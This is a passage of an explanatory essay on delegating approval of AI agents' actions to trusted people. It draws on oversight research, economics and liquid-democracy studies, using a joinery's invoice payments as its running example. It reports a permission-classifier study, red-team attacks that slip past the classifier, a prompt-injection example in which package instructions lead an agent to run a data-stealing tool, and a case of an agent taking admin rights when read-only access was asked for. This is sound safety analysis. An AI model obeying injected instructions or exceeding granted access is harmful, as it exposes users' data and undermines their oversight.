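# Delegating oversight of AI to trusted people, and whether human control stays safe

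## Who oversees, on whose behalf, and what makes oversight work

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it is about to cause harm or has already done so. Oversight is most needed for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction and can send messages, change files and move money. Developers build agents to pause at certain points and ask for permission, usually from the person who set the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on these users. In delegated oversight, the user instead has another person decide on their behalf whether the AI may go ahead.

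In a hypothetical joinery with six employees, the owner lets an AI agent handle the bills. The agent asks her to approve a payment of 9,400 euros to a timber supplier, but the bank account differs from the one on last month's invoice. She is away on a job and will not look at her phone before evening. The supplier will hold back the next delivery until the money arrives, so somebody else has to approve or reject the payment. Software of this kind exists. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the payments companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust had launched a live trial in which AI agents start and complete payments of approved invoices on suppliers' websites. Small firms have shown more interest in AI that keeps track of their bills than in AI that pays them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices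 Inside Supplier Portals* (2026).

The user (economists say "principal") is the person or organisation on whose behalf the AI acts, here the joinery and its owner. An overseer is a human who can approve, refuse, stop or correct an AI system's actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats user and overseer as roles that one person can combine, as the owner does on an ordinary day when she wants the timber and also judges the payment. Own review, in which the user judges the AI's actions personally, is the baseline for comparing any delegate. This baseline is lower than it sounds. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who pursue their own goal while also checking the agent's accuracy, weighing the safety of each step and trying to foresee what might follow. Under a stream of requests, many of them stop looking closely at what they approve.

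A human is in the loop when the AI's action needs a human's approval before it takes effect. Some writers use the phrase more loosely, for anyone who gives a system feedback or labels its data. Even required approval gives less protection than people hope. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains that what approvers can catch depends on what they see, so someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details. If the agent asks the joinery to approve "this week's supplier payments", the joinery won't see that an account number has changed. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the organisation FAR.AI, sets a far more demanding standard. Before a consequential action, such as a large transaction, the AI would have to make sure that the human understands the reasons, costs and benefits, perhaps with a quiz.

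### Who could answer in the owner's place

The owner could forward the request to somebody she knows, such as her accountant of ten years or a brother-in-law who used to keep a shop's books. She chooses this person based on what she knows of their honesty and skill. However, they may know nothing about her current orders, and a relative helping as a favour would not lose a job for approving the request carelessly.

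She could also leave it to an employee of her own organisation. Her bookkeeper has the order file open and can ring the supplier on the number the firm has always used. He answers to her and she sees his work every week. In a larger organisation the user may not know the employee at all, and then has to rely on the job description and the manager instead of the personal acquaintance that a firm of six allows.

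The company that supplies the AI might offer its own staff as reviewers. They would see requests from thousands of customers and recognise the mistakes their software tends to make, but they would not know that the joinery ordered only half a load of oak. The owner cannot pick the individual reviewer, and the supplier earns money when customers find the product quick and trouble-free. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, worries that even outside auditors may drift towards the interests of technology companies whose repeat business they want, and the supplier's own employees have closer ties to it than an outside auditor does.

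One reason to hand the question to a person, instead of giving the agent better instructions, is that a person can be corrected in conversation. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, note that management theory takes this for granted about human subordinates. A manager can ask whether they see why something matters, hear the answer, and clear up a misunderstanding. A conversation with an AI agent is not guaranteed to change its underlying dispositions. The advantage of using a person is smaller when that person is more distant. The owner can easily have such a conversation with her bookkeeper, but hardly with an anonymous reviewer at a software company.

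### Two meanings of "safe"

Suppose the owner asks whether control stays safe if the bookkeeper approves payments. She could be asking whether he would do at least as well as she would, or whether he would do well enough for what is at stake. He could easily meet one standard and fail the other, as some invented figures show.

Suppose the joinery receives ten fraudulent or mistaken payment requests in a year, each for 5,000 euros. The owner, reading them between jobs, stops six, and the firm loses 20,000 euros. The bookkeeper would stop eight, for a loss of 10,000 euros. If the joinery cannot survive losing more than 5,000 euros a year, neither of them is good enough, even though the bookkeeper is the better reviewer. Now suppose it receives ten wrong stationery orders, each for 30 euros. The owner would stop nine, for a loss of 30 euros, and an apprentice would stop five, for a loss of 150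 euros. The apprentice is a worse reviewer than the owner but is still good enough to check stationery orders.

If *n* harmful requests arrive, each would cause a loss of *L*, and the overseer's catch rate (the share of harmful actions that the overseer stops) is *c*, the expected loss is *n*(1 − *c*)*L*. A delegate matches the user's own review if the delegate's *c* is at least as high as the user's, but is "good enough" only if the expected loss stays below what the user can bear. When the harms differ in size, catch rates alone can mislead even when comparing the delegate with the user. A delegate who stops eight small frauds and misses two ruinous ones has a higher catch rate than a user who stops only the two ruinous ones, but has not done better.

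Much of the literature uses a standard of "good enough". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective when the degree suffices for the context. They leave open how much suffices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers some guidance by recommending human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Comparing delegated oversight with the owner's own review avoids having to settle what "safe enough" means, but the answer depends on the conditions in which the owner would do the review. The bookkeeper may look worse than the owner working at her desk on a quiet morning, but on this particular Tuesday the real alternative is the owner reviewing on her phone halfway up a staircase.

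### Four conditions, and what delegation does to them

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Delegation can supply a condition the user lacks or just as easily remove one the user had.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a difference to the relevant part of the world. The owner on the staircase has none until evening, so handing the decision to someone at a desk restores it. But the bookkeeper has this power only if his refusal stops the payment. If only the owner's login can block a payment, and she doesn't read his emailed refusal until eight o'clock, he has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to influence the system. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace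 where people ignore what the overseer does.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed a milder version for three months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. Eight tutors at a German university oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor read anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on at least five a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it change what students saw, and used it only once to update the assistant. The tutors doubted that their work mattered, and a better interface did not remove that doubt. Faas and colleagues conclude that the oversight arrangement itself was at fault, because it had no closed loop from a tutor's correction to the system's behaviour. A study of eight tutors in one course does not show how common this is, but the mechanism would be the same in any organisation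 that collects its overseers' objections without acting on them.

Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the decision at hand: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. A delegate may well have better access than the user. For example, the bookkeeper might know whether the timber supplier changed banks in spring. But every delegation adds a handover, and what the owner knows gets lost there unless she passes it on. Gaube and colleagues separate three ways epistemic access can fail, each of which needs its own remedy. The account number may be missing from the bookkeeper's screen, he may overlook it when it is there, or he may notice the change and take it for routine.

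Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the overseer's ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A rested bookkeeper has an advantage over an owner at the end of a twelve-hour day, but loses it if he approves payments for five firms and gets two hundred requests before lunch. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how it leads people to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. A reliable system makes the bias more likely, because on most days the overseer can reasonably attend to something else. An agent that has paid four hundred invoices correctly is therefore harder to oversee than one that makes mistakes every week.

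An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce risk while giving other legitimate interests their due. Delegation can help here too. The owner needs the timber by Thursday and so has a reason to want the payment to be fine. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar role conflict in hiring, where a manager must correct an AI's unfairness and also invite only the candidates who look best. A bookkeeper with no stake in the delivery date can check the account number more impartially. But he may have other stakes, such as a friend at the supplier or a boss who demands a written explanation for every refusal and none for any approval. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intent, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. Of the four conditions, fitting intentions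 are the hardest for a user to verify by looking at the software.

The conditions describe a single person in a single situation, and delegation tends to divide them among several people. The owner knows what she ordered, the bookkeeper has the time, and the accountant holds the bank login. Each might assume that one of the others is doing the checking. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they used their own template to document the oversight of a hiring system, where responsibility could be lost between two formally designated overseers. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for preventing a harm. On this account, a delegate who has the title of overseer but cannot see the account number is not morally to blame for missing it, whatever their legal duties.

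### Before the payment or after it

Overseers also differ in when they act. In what Laux calls first-degree oversight, the human helps make the decision and can affect the initial outcome. Examples include a doctor who weighs an AI's suggested diagnosis and a judge who reads a computed risk score before ruling. In second-degree oversight, the human can only correct or reverse a decision already made, as auditors and appeal bodies do. Meta uses both kinds, with moderators who judge posts that its automated filter passes to them and a separate Oversight Board that hears appeals. In 2022 the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had taken down.

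In the joinery, the bookkeeper who approves Tuesday's payment is a first-degree overseer. An accountant who reviews all the payments at the end of the month is a second-degree one. She has more time and can see patterns, such as three invoices from a firm nobody remembers hiring. Later review can correct the mistaken removal of a post, because the post can be restored, but 9,400 euros sent to a stranger's account may never be recovered. When a payment can't be reversed, her review can only protect later payments.

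Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sharpen the distinction by asking what happens if the human does nothing. An approval requirement is a gate, because the payment waits until someone approves it. A veto window is a switch, because the payment goes through unless someone stops it in time. Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine it has become. The difference matters a good deal when the overseer is a delegate, because delegates are sometimes away. If the bookkeeper is away from his desk, the joinery gets a late delivery with a gate but loses the money with a switch.

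Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people in the corrective position who are prepared and able to intervene. By their definition, someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but is not overseeing. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, instead use "control" for operational measures before or during an action, and "oversight" for later review and for governance. They too warn that a human in the loop can merely make an automated process look supervised. Laux's earlier, broader usage suits delegation better, since a user who hands over approvals needs a word for the person who takes them on. The narrower usage still correctly reflects that having a person in the chain of decisions is no evidence of protection.

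Gates and switches don't help with requests that never reach a person. Baum and colleagues argue that continuous review of an agent's every action would defeat the purpose of having one, so the user must also set boundaries in advance and specify when the agent has to hand a decision back. The owner might tell her agent to pay anything under 500 euros without asking. The bookkeeper would then have far fewer requests to approve, but a fraudster who knows the rule could send twenty invoices of 470 euros, 9,400 in all, without the bookkeeper seeing a single request. The accountant, who sees the whole month's list, would be the first person with a chance to notice.

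## Deciding whether to delegate, and to whom

Before delegating her approvals to anyone, the joinery's owner needs to estimate how many dangerous requests she would stop herself, because a delegate has to stop more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that the estimate should be low. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer, and users previously approved its actions one prompt at a time. In "auto mode", a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic compared auto mode with human review before making it the default.

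### What users catch on their own

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the classifier let through. Refusals fell as sessions went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% once testers had answered 50 or more prompts.

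Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users have at some point either bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. When review is left to these users, it often doesn't happen. Users overall reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so people do read some of what the software shows them. Plans presumably come up less often than commands and give users more information about what they will get.

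The experiment is a limited guide to the joinery. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a database had been wiped. A programmer protecting her own company's data might check more carefully, although the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that performed better. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Most importantly for delegation, nobody in the study had oversight as their job. The testers were trying to code while prompts interrupted them, unlike a bookkeeper whose job is to check payments.

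Data from real projects show the same pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may be working on riskier systems, which weakens the comparison. The 13.6% is therefore best read as an estimate for a busy, distracted user, closer to the owner on her staircase than at her desk.

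### Why a supervisor may check when the owner would not

Long before there were AI agents, economists had a reason to expect owners to be careless when they review work themselves: an owner who trusts the work gains nothing by checking it. *Timing of Verification Procedures* (Strausz, 2005) models a worker who chooses whether to work or shirk, and an owner who pays him a wage unless she catches him shirking. Each check costs her money. If she were certain that he works, she would not check, but if she never checked, he would have no reason to work. The only equilibrium is therefore one in which he sometimes shirks and she sometimes checks.

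For example, if the wage is 100 euros, the effort costs the worker the equivalent of 40, and a check costs the owner 10, he works 90% of the time and she checks 40% of the time. He then averages 60 euros whether he works or shirks. A check costs her 10 euros and saves her a tenth of the wage on average, which is also 10. In general, the worker shirks with a probability equal to the cost of a check divided by the wage. The owner can't get him to work every day by promising to check, because if he always worked, she would have no reason to keep the promise. An owner who sees an apparent success before deciding whether to check is more confident that the worker did his job, so she needs more at stake to justify checking. Owners of AI agents are often in that position, such as when they read that all invoices went out before deciding whether to open any.

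Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, finds that an owner gains by hiring a supervisor to monitor for her, even though the supervisor costs money and is no better at monitoring than she is. The gain comes from two effects.

The incentive effect comes from having a second person to pay. When the owner checks the work herself, the worker's wage must motivate both him to work and her to check, because she saves his wage if she catches him shirking. If she delegates the checking, she can reward a supervisor separately for finding faults, and so set the worker's pay and the supervisor's motivation independently.

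The commitment effect arises because a supervisor who doesn't pay the bonus has less reason than the owner to lie about the result of a check. If only the owner sees the result, she can claim that the work was poor and keep the bonus, and a worker who knows this won't trust the promise of a bonus. Delegating the check therefore lets the owner credibly offer pay schemes that the worker wouldn't believe if she did the checking herself. Will (1998), in *External vs Internal Monitors*, similarly summarizes Strausz as finding that delegation widens the choice of contracts and commits the owner to revealing the evidence. The worker might bribe the supervisor to keep quiet. Strausz finds that such collusion caps the rewards and weakens the commitment effect, but that delegation remains profitable because of the incentive effect.

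The result depends on its assumptions, and the joinery meets only some of them. The owner and the supervisor must be equally able to monitor, so the result doesn't support delegating to someone who can't see the order file. The owner must also be unable to commit herself to checking. She would have less need of a supervisor if her software refused to release any payment until she had entered the account number by hand. Finally, the supervisor must gain something by finding faults. A bookkeeper on a fixed salary who also expects invoice number 401 to be fine has as little reason to check it as the owner does. The part of the model about the worker fits an AI agent poorly because the agent draws no wage, although the fraudsters who send false invoices do respond to how often somebody checks.

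Mookherjee's *Delegation as Commitment* models a government that audits tax returns and can commit only to overall totals. If it hands audit policy to a manager and rewards the manager according to those totals, it does as well as if it could commit to every detail. It does worse if it commits to the same totals but keeps the authority itself. Angelucci and Russo's *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (2012) models supervisors who can make secret deals with the worker and whose findings nobody else can verify. Such a supervisor is useful only if the principal appoints them before the worker acts. For the joinery, this is an argument for naming the bookkeeper as overseer when the agent starts work, instead of looking for someone when a doubtful request arrives.

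### A rule for the decision

Whether a delegate stops a dangerous action depends on four steps. The request has to reach the delegate, who has to see the danger and be willing to refuse, and the refusal has to take effect. If each chance is measured among the cases that got through the steps before it, the catch rate is their product:

*c* = P(arrives) × P(seen) × P(willing) × P(effective)

Suppose 95% of dangerous requests reach the bookkeeper, he sees the danger in 60% of those, he is willing to refuse 90% of the requests he sees are dangerous, and 98% of his refusals take effect. His catch rate is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.50, so about five of every ten dangerous actions get past him. But a user who catches 13.6%, like the testers, lets 8.6 through, so delegation prevents about 3.7 more harms out of ten.

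These four chances are invented, but they show that small failures at each step can remove the advantage. If the other three stay the same, the bookkeeper must see the danger in at least 16% of the requests that reach him to equal the testers. If he looked no more closely than they did, he would catch 11%, and the owner would be better off without him, because she loses nothing to lost messages or ignored refusals. The steps may also be weakest where the harm is largest. Someone who readily refuses a 300-euro order may hesitate to hold up 30,000 euros that the boss has been waiting for, and an average willingness of 90% would hide that difference.

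A delegate might also turn against the user, a risk that doesn't arise when the user reviews the actions himself. Suppose there is a 1% chance of betrayal over the period in which the ten dangerous actions arrive. The gain of 3.67 ordinary harms disappears if the betrayal would do about 367 times as much damage as one ordinary harm (3.67 ÷ 0.01). If a false invoice costs the joinery 5,000 euros, the betrayal would have to cost more than 1.8 million euros to cancel the gain. A bookkeeper who can release at most 50,000 euros can't do that much damage. A 1% chance that he betrays the joinery costs it at most 500 euros on average, against a gain of about 18,000.

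With *n* and *L* as in the earlier formula for expected loss, catch rates *c*<sub>d</sub> for the delegate and *c*<sub>u</sub> for the user, a chance *b* of a betrayal that costs *B*, and *K* for everything else the delegate costs (pay, delay, harmless actions refused by mistake), the user should delegate if

*n*(*c*<sub>d</sub> − *c*<sub>u</sub>)*L* > *bB* + *K*

People will mostly disagree about *c*<sub>u</sub> in a particular case. An owner who would stop four of the ten harms herself gains only one prevented harm from this bookkeeper, and a betrayal about 103 times as bad as an ordinary harm cancels that gain. If she would stop six, as the owner reading between jobs did in the earlier example, she should do the review herself even if the bookkeeper would never betray her. *B* also matters because it has no general upper limit. In a small firm the bank balance limits it, but where an overseer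 can approve actions that no one could ever repair, a betrayal may do far more damage than 367 ordinary harms. A 1% chance of betrayal (by bribery or threats, for instance) is then far too high.

### A person or a program

The automated classifier looks much better than the bookkeeper by the same arithmetic. If it catches 89%, about 1.1 of the ten dangerous actions get through, compared with five for the bookkeeper. Its block rate also stayed level however long the session lasted. Adding the testers to the classifier would have stopped only six more of the 1,053 commands, for a total of 943.

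The 89%, though, applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately ambiguous about what was permitted, and the check missed far more than its maker had reported. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve each action. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation, especially on attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a harmless-looking download tool before testing, but the tool is malicious and sends the user's data away. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

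The check still misses some deliberate attacks, even after Anthropic improved it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against those that had worked. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary use, so 7% is not an estimate of the everyday miss rate, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one attack to work.

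A person is better suited to the joinery's problem than an automated check. A check like auto mode compares an action with the user's request and with general rules about danger. In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch. The payment of 9,400 euros has no such mismatch, because the owner did ask the agent to pay the timber supplier and the invoice is real. Every supplier payment is also irreversible and goes outside the firm, so a check that blocked on those grounds would block them all. Somebody can identify the fraudulent payment by ringing the supplier.

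A sensible division is for the program to review the many actions whose danger can be judged from the action alone, and for a person to review the few whose danger depends on something else. Auto mode already does this in a limited way, by falling back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic also still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on). That advice is hard to reconcile with a study in which people missed 86% of the dangerous commands. It makes more sense if the reviews are rare and the user gives them careful attention, but the study didn't test that kind of review. A user who can't give them that attention has a reason to delegate the reviews to someone who can.

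### Expertise and shared aims

The best delegate would know more than the user and want exactly what the user wants. Real candidates usually meet one of these conditions better than the other. The joinery's accountant has seen dozens of invoice frauds, but cares more than the owner does about tidy books and less about whether customers get their kitchens on time. The bookkeeper knows how the owner thinks, but has seen perhaps two frauds.

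Political scientists and economists have a rule of thumb called the ally principle, which is to delegate to those who share your aims and give them more freedom the closer their aims are to yours. The reason is that a delegate's knowledge helps the user only if the delegate uses it for the user's purposes. An expert in invoice fraud who wants a fraudulent payment to go through is more dangerous than someone who wants the same but knows nothing about fraud, because the expert knows how to make the payment look right.

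Will works out what the principle implies for people who monitor. A firm must decide whether to reorganise, which is worth doing only if something is wrong. It can have an employee find out or hire an outside consultant. Either one has to make an effort that the firm can't observe, and without that effort the verdict is no better than a coin toss. Only the employee has to live with the consequences. An employee who will benefit if the firm discovers the trouble wants to know the truth anyway, so he needs less pay to look for it. One who will lose his job if the truth comes out prefers the coin toss. Will proves that the firm should use the employee if his interests are aligned with its own, and the consultant if they are not.

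Insiders therefore do better at spotting problems that come from outside, such as a shift in demand that threatens everyone, and outsiders at spotting internal ones such as overstaffing. The bookkeeper is a natural overseer of supplier payments, since a fraud hurts the firm he depends on. He would be a poor choice to judge whether the agent does the bookkeeping well enough to make half his job unnecessary, and the owner should ask someone else about that. (When the overseer works for a company that profits from the answer, the conflict is larger and harder to avoid.)

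The result is less solid than its "if and only if" suggests. Will tries two other assumptions about what monitors learn. If effort makes the monitor more likely to find something but doesn't make the findings more accurate, the better choice depends on what the firm does when nothing turns up. If the firm can't verify what the monitor reports, the insider is always at least as good. An owner can't easily tell which assumption fits her firm, so the ally principle is best treated as a default that evidence about a particular person can override.

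It also doesn't settle how much expertise to give up for loyalty. The four-step product helps because expertise mostly raises the chance that the delegate sees the danger, while shared aims mostly raise the chance that the delegate is willing to refuse. If the accountant sees 80% of dangers and would refuse in 70% of those cases, the product is 0.56, compared with 0.54 for a bookkeeper who sees 60% and would refuse in 90%. They are nearly equal on ordinary frauds, so the choice depends on which is less likely to betray the owner and how much damage each could do.

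### When many people trust the same expert

When a whole group can delegate, rather than a single user, choosing delegates who know more can make the group's decisions worse. The research on this concerns liquid democracy, in which everyone may either vote on an issue or hand their vote to someone else, who can pass it on along with any other votes they have collected. The German Pirate Party used this system, and some blockchain-based organisations that control billions of dollars use it now.

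Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, study groups that choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each voter has a fixed chance of being right and may delegate only to someone whose chance is higher by a set margin, an assumption that strongly favours delegation. They look for a delegation method that meets two conditions. The first, "do no harm", requires any loss of accuracy compared with direct voting to shrink towards zero as the group grows. The second, "positive gain", requires the method to be clearly more accurate than direct voting in some large groups. They prove that no "local" method meets both conditions, where "local" means that voters decide for themselves, based on the people they know, without central coordination.

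Their simplest example has one expert who is right four times out of five, and other voters who are each right two times out of three. All the voters know the expert and delegate to them, so the group is right 80% of the time, however large it is. If they all voted directly, their errors would tend to cancel out, and in a large group the majority would almost certainly be right. This is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which holds when voters err independently and each is more often right than wrong. In this example, three voters do equally well either way, but five voting directly are right 83% of the time. *Optimizing Viscous Democracy (2024)* gives a similar example, in which an expert who is right 90% of the time does worse alone than in a majority vote with two people who are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right in 92.8% of cases.

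Defenders of liquid democracy reply that this requires an extreme network. Kahng and colleagues show that centrally limiting how many votes one person can collect restores both guarantees under mild assumptions. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy (2021)* proves that delegation does no harm if, with high probability, the largest number of votes held by one person stays small relative to the electorate and the average competence behind the votes rises by a fixed amount. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy (2022)* argues that in a real electorate with limits on votes per person, the harmful patterns would survive only in small pockets, which the other voters would outvote. But votes do concentrate in practice. Kahng and colleagues cite a report that one Pirate Party member, a linguistics professor, had gathered so many votes that his own was "like a decree".

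The literature has not settled whether delegation makes group decisions more accurate. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance (2025)* concludes that liquid democracy may be less accurate than both direct voting and elected representatives. *Resilient Liquid Democracy (2026)* interprets the theory as showing that delegation helps only under some conditions, and notes that it does at least as well as direct voting when voters choose their delegates independently and mildly prefer competent ones. Newer work such as *Liquid democracy under vote correlation (2026)* applies the same two tests to voters whose errors are correlated, a case closer to that of reviewers who all read the same screen. Arguments for delegation that rely on large numbers of voters offer little reassurance about overseers, who work in groups of three or five.

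For groups of that size, the most useful evidence comes from *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), which proves that a finite group with known experts can always gain from some delegation, provided that people use it sparingly. In one example, an expert is right 70% of the time and four others are right between 50% and 70% of the time, each knowing their own figure. If all five vote, the group is right 71.7% of the time. This rises to 73.1% if only those below about 54% delegate, and falls to the expert's 70% if all four do. Under the best rule, some people vote even when they know that the expert is better informed, because their independent opinion helps the group more than giving the expert another vote.

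Three hundred people then played this game for money, in groups of five with one expert or groups of fifteen with three experts. They delegated two to three and a half times as often as the best rule recommends. In three out of four comparisons, groups with delegation did worse than simple majority voting, though the differences were not statistically significant. Mooers and colleagues therefore simulated 100,000 repetitions from the recorded choices. When the two methods disagreed, majority voting was right more than two thirds of the time. Letting people abstain worked better than letting them delegate. People also delegated too much in a further experiment, in which they judged for one second which way a cloud of dots was moving, without knowing how accurate they or the experts were.

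Knowing potential delegates personally may help people choose competent ones, but perhaps without making the group's decisions more accurate. Mooers and colleagues describe an experiment by Berinsky and colleagues (2025) in which groups of acquaintances answered general knowledge questions and could name one another as delegates. Votes tended to go to more competent people, yet the groups were not significantly more accurate than under majority voting. Results are even harder to predict when some voters are partisans, who want one outcome whatever the facts. *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes* (Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues, 2023) shows that liquid democracy with partisans has some stable outcomes that are better than both direct and representative voting, and others that are worse than both.

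These findings give the joinery's owner no reason to keep the approvals herself. Mooers and colleagues point out that when a decision involves only one person and one expert, delegating to the expert is always the better choice. They suspect that people in groups delegate too much because they reason as if they were alone, comparing themselves with the expert and forgetting that others are doing the same. The warning applies where delegation replaces several judgements with one. If three managers each used to check large payments and now all leave it to the finance director, the firm may have lost accuracy, even if the director is the best judge of the four.

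The same applies on a larger scale to AI suppliers that review requests for their customers. If a fraudster sends the same false invoice to a thousand firms, and each firm has its own reviewer who stops it half the time, about 500 firms will lose money, almost certainly between 450 and 550. If they all rely on one team that recognises 60% of such frauds, the average falls to 400. But the team's decision will be the same for every firm, so there is a 40% chance that all thousand lose money at once. Each firm is right to choose the team because it lowers that firm's own risk, but an insurer who covers all of them might prefer the thousand separate reviewers, to avoid having to pay every firm at once.

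### Judgements to keep

The discussion so far has assumed that each question has a right answer that doesn't depend on who is asking, such as whether the account belongs to the supplier. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy (2018)* drops that assumption. Its voters try to express their own "type", roughly what they want, and voting takes effort. An expert then has no general advantage, since someone can know a great deal about timber without knowing which finish the owner likes.

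A delegate who knows his own preferences better than the owner knows hers can still choose worse for her if their tastes differ. Suppose the choice is between two options, and the delegate identifies his own preference correctly 95% of the time but shares the owner's taste in only 70% of such choices. He picks what she wants if he is right about himself and they agree, or if he is wrong about himself and they differ, so his chance of picking it is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.68. If she gets her own preference right 90% of the time, even while distracted, delegating lowers her chance of getting what she wants by 22 percentage points. To match her, he would have to share her taste in about 95% of choices, which might be true of a business partner of twenty years but of few other people.

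One way to recognise such judgements is to ask whether two honest people with all the facts could still disagree. They could disagree about whether to forgive an ill customer for paying late, how blunt a letter in the owner's name should be, whether to stay with a slow supplier who gave her credit in her first year, or how much risk of fraud is worth taking to get the timber by Thursday. The owner loses something if she delegates any of these, however capable the delegate. She can hand over a whole class of them only if she first says what she wants, for instance that ill customers always get another month. Even then, the unusual cases should come back to her.

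The high rejection rate for plans in Anthropic's data fits this, though other explanations are possible. A plan shows users how the agent interprets their wishes before it acts, and people who barely check a shell command may have firm opinions about that. This suggests that the owner should keep reviewing plans and delegate the review of payments. The owner would decide each Monday which suppliers to pay early and which jobs come first, and the bookkeeper would check the account numbers, which plans don't show.

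Many requests mix the two kinds of question, and it helps to separate them. On Tuesday the bookkeeper can ring the timber supplier to find out whether the new account is genuine. Suppose the supplier confirms that it is, and adds that he is short of cash and would be grateful for next month's money in advance. The bookkeeper can work out whether the joinery can afford this, but he has to ask the owner in the evening whether she wants to do the supplier a favour.

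## When the overseers are employees of a company with a stake in the outcome

The joinery's owner pays the bookkeeper who protects her interests. If she lets the AI supplier's staff approve payments instead, they judge on her behalf, but the supplier sets their pay, targets and promotions, and it may benefit when they approve a payment. Doctors employed by insurers and engineers employed by aircraft makers have worked under this kind of conflict for years, and safety staff at AI companies now do too.

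An employer can affect each of the four steps that determine a catch rate. It decides which requests reach reviewers, how long they get to look at each one, what happens to their careers if they object, and whether anyone acts on their objections. Ranking reviewers each month by the number of cases they clear may be enough to make them approve dangerous requests, even if nobody asks them to.

### What it costs to object

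An employee who has noticed a problem can give the answer his employer prefers, or he can object. Let *r* be what objecting costs him personally, for instance in lost bonus. If he goes along, he suffers only if the mistake comes to light, which happens with probability *q* and then costs him *p*. Most people also mind letting somebody come to harm, so let *v* be what he would give up to prevent it. He objects if

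*v* + *qp* > *r*

Suppose an objection costs a reviewer 50 euros in bonus, a discovered mistake costs him 400, and 5% of mistakes are discovered. Going along with a mistake then costs him 20 euros on average, so he objects only if he would pay more than 30 euros to protect a stranger. If rechecking raises the share of mistakes discovered to 20%, the expected penalty rises to 80 euros, and even a reviewer who cares about nobody else will object. If the employer instead stops penalising objections, anyone who cares at all about the stranger will object.

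Few people consciously make this calculation, and the inequality leaves out habit, loyalty and the wish to be left alone. It also applies only to dangers the reviewer has seen, and an employer can make sure he sees very few by allowing him only a few seconds per case.

### Doctors who confirm an insurer's denials

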